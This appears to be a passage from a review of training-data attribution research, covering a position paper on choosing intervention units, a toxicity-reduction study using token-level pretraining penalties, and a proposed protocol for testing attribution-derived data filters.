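Matlin and colleagues advise developers to attribute behaviour to the unit they can intervene on. If a developer can change only the share of each category of text in the training mixture, the attribution should estimate the effect of changing that share. Documents within a large category can have opposite effects, and the sum of their scores may not equal the effect of the whole category.

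Coalson and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce toxic output from a 160-million-parameter language model. Removing documents according to their influence scores worked poorly. Dropping the highest-ranked 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%, and dropping half of them reduced it by 33% but noticeably damaged the model's general language ability. The document scores had combined the influence of toxic passages with that of shared function words and stray tokens in harmless text. When the researchers instead penalised particular groups of tokens during pretraining, toxicity on new prompts fell by a factor of 4 to 10 and fluency stayed within the limits they had set. The same token choices worked for models with up to a billion parameters, but only on the same corpus.

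The advice also applies to time. A developer who can change the mixture only at a few checkpoints has little use for a score at each step, and one who can't control the order of the data has little use for separate early and late scores. The advice doesn't settle which unit best explains a trained model when nobody plans to intervene.

Matlin and colleagues argue for a position without reporting new experiments, but they state what would refute it. They claim that attribution can reveal properties of useful text, which developers can turn into a simple filter and apply to new data. The claim fails if, for the same total computation, such filters don't beat ones that take less computation to build, such as those based on how predictable a text is to a small model. The total includes the computation used for attribution, so the methods that need less can use the difference for more training.

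The researchers' illustrative protocol would compute attribution on a 10-billion-token sample, derive a filter from it, and use the filter to select 10 billion tokens from a separate pool to train a new billion-parameter model. Training would be run at least three times for each method. The filter would have to improve results on unfamiliar tests of the target ability without lowering accuracy on other tasks by more than about half a percentage point. Failure on two different abilities would refute the position at that scale.

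The protocol includes a branch that starts halfway through training, so it could show whether a filter's value changes with the stage. But it doesn't compare filters derived from whole-example scores with filters derived from stage or pair scores, so even a clear success wouldn't show whether the time-indexed scores were worth the extra computation. Testing this would require another arm with the same budget and data, differing only in the unit of attribution.
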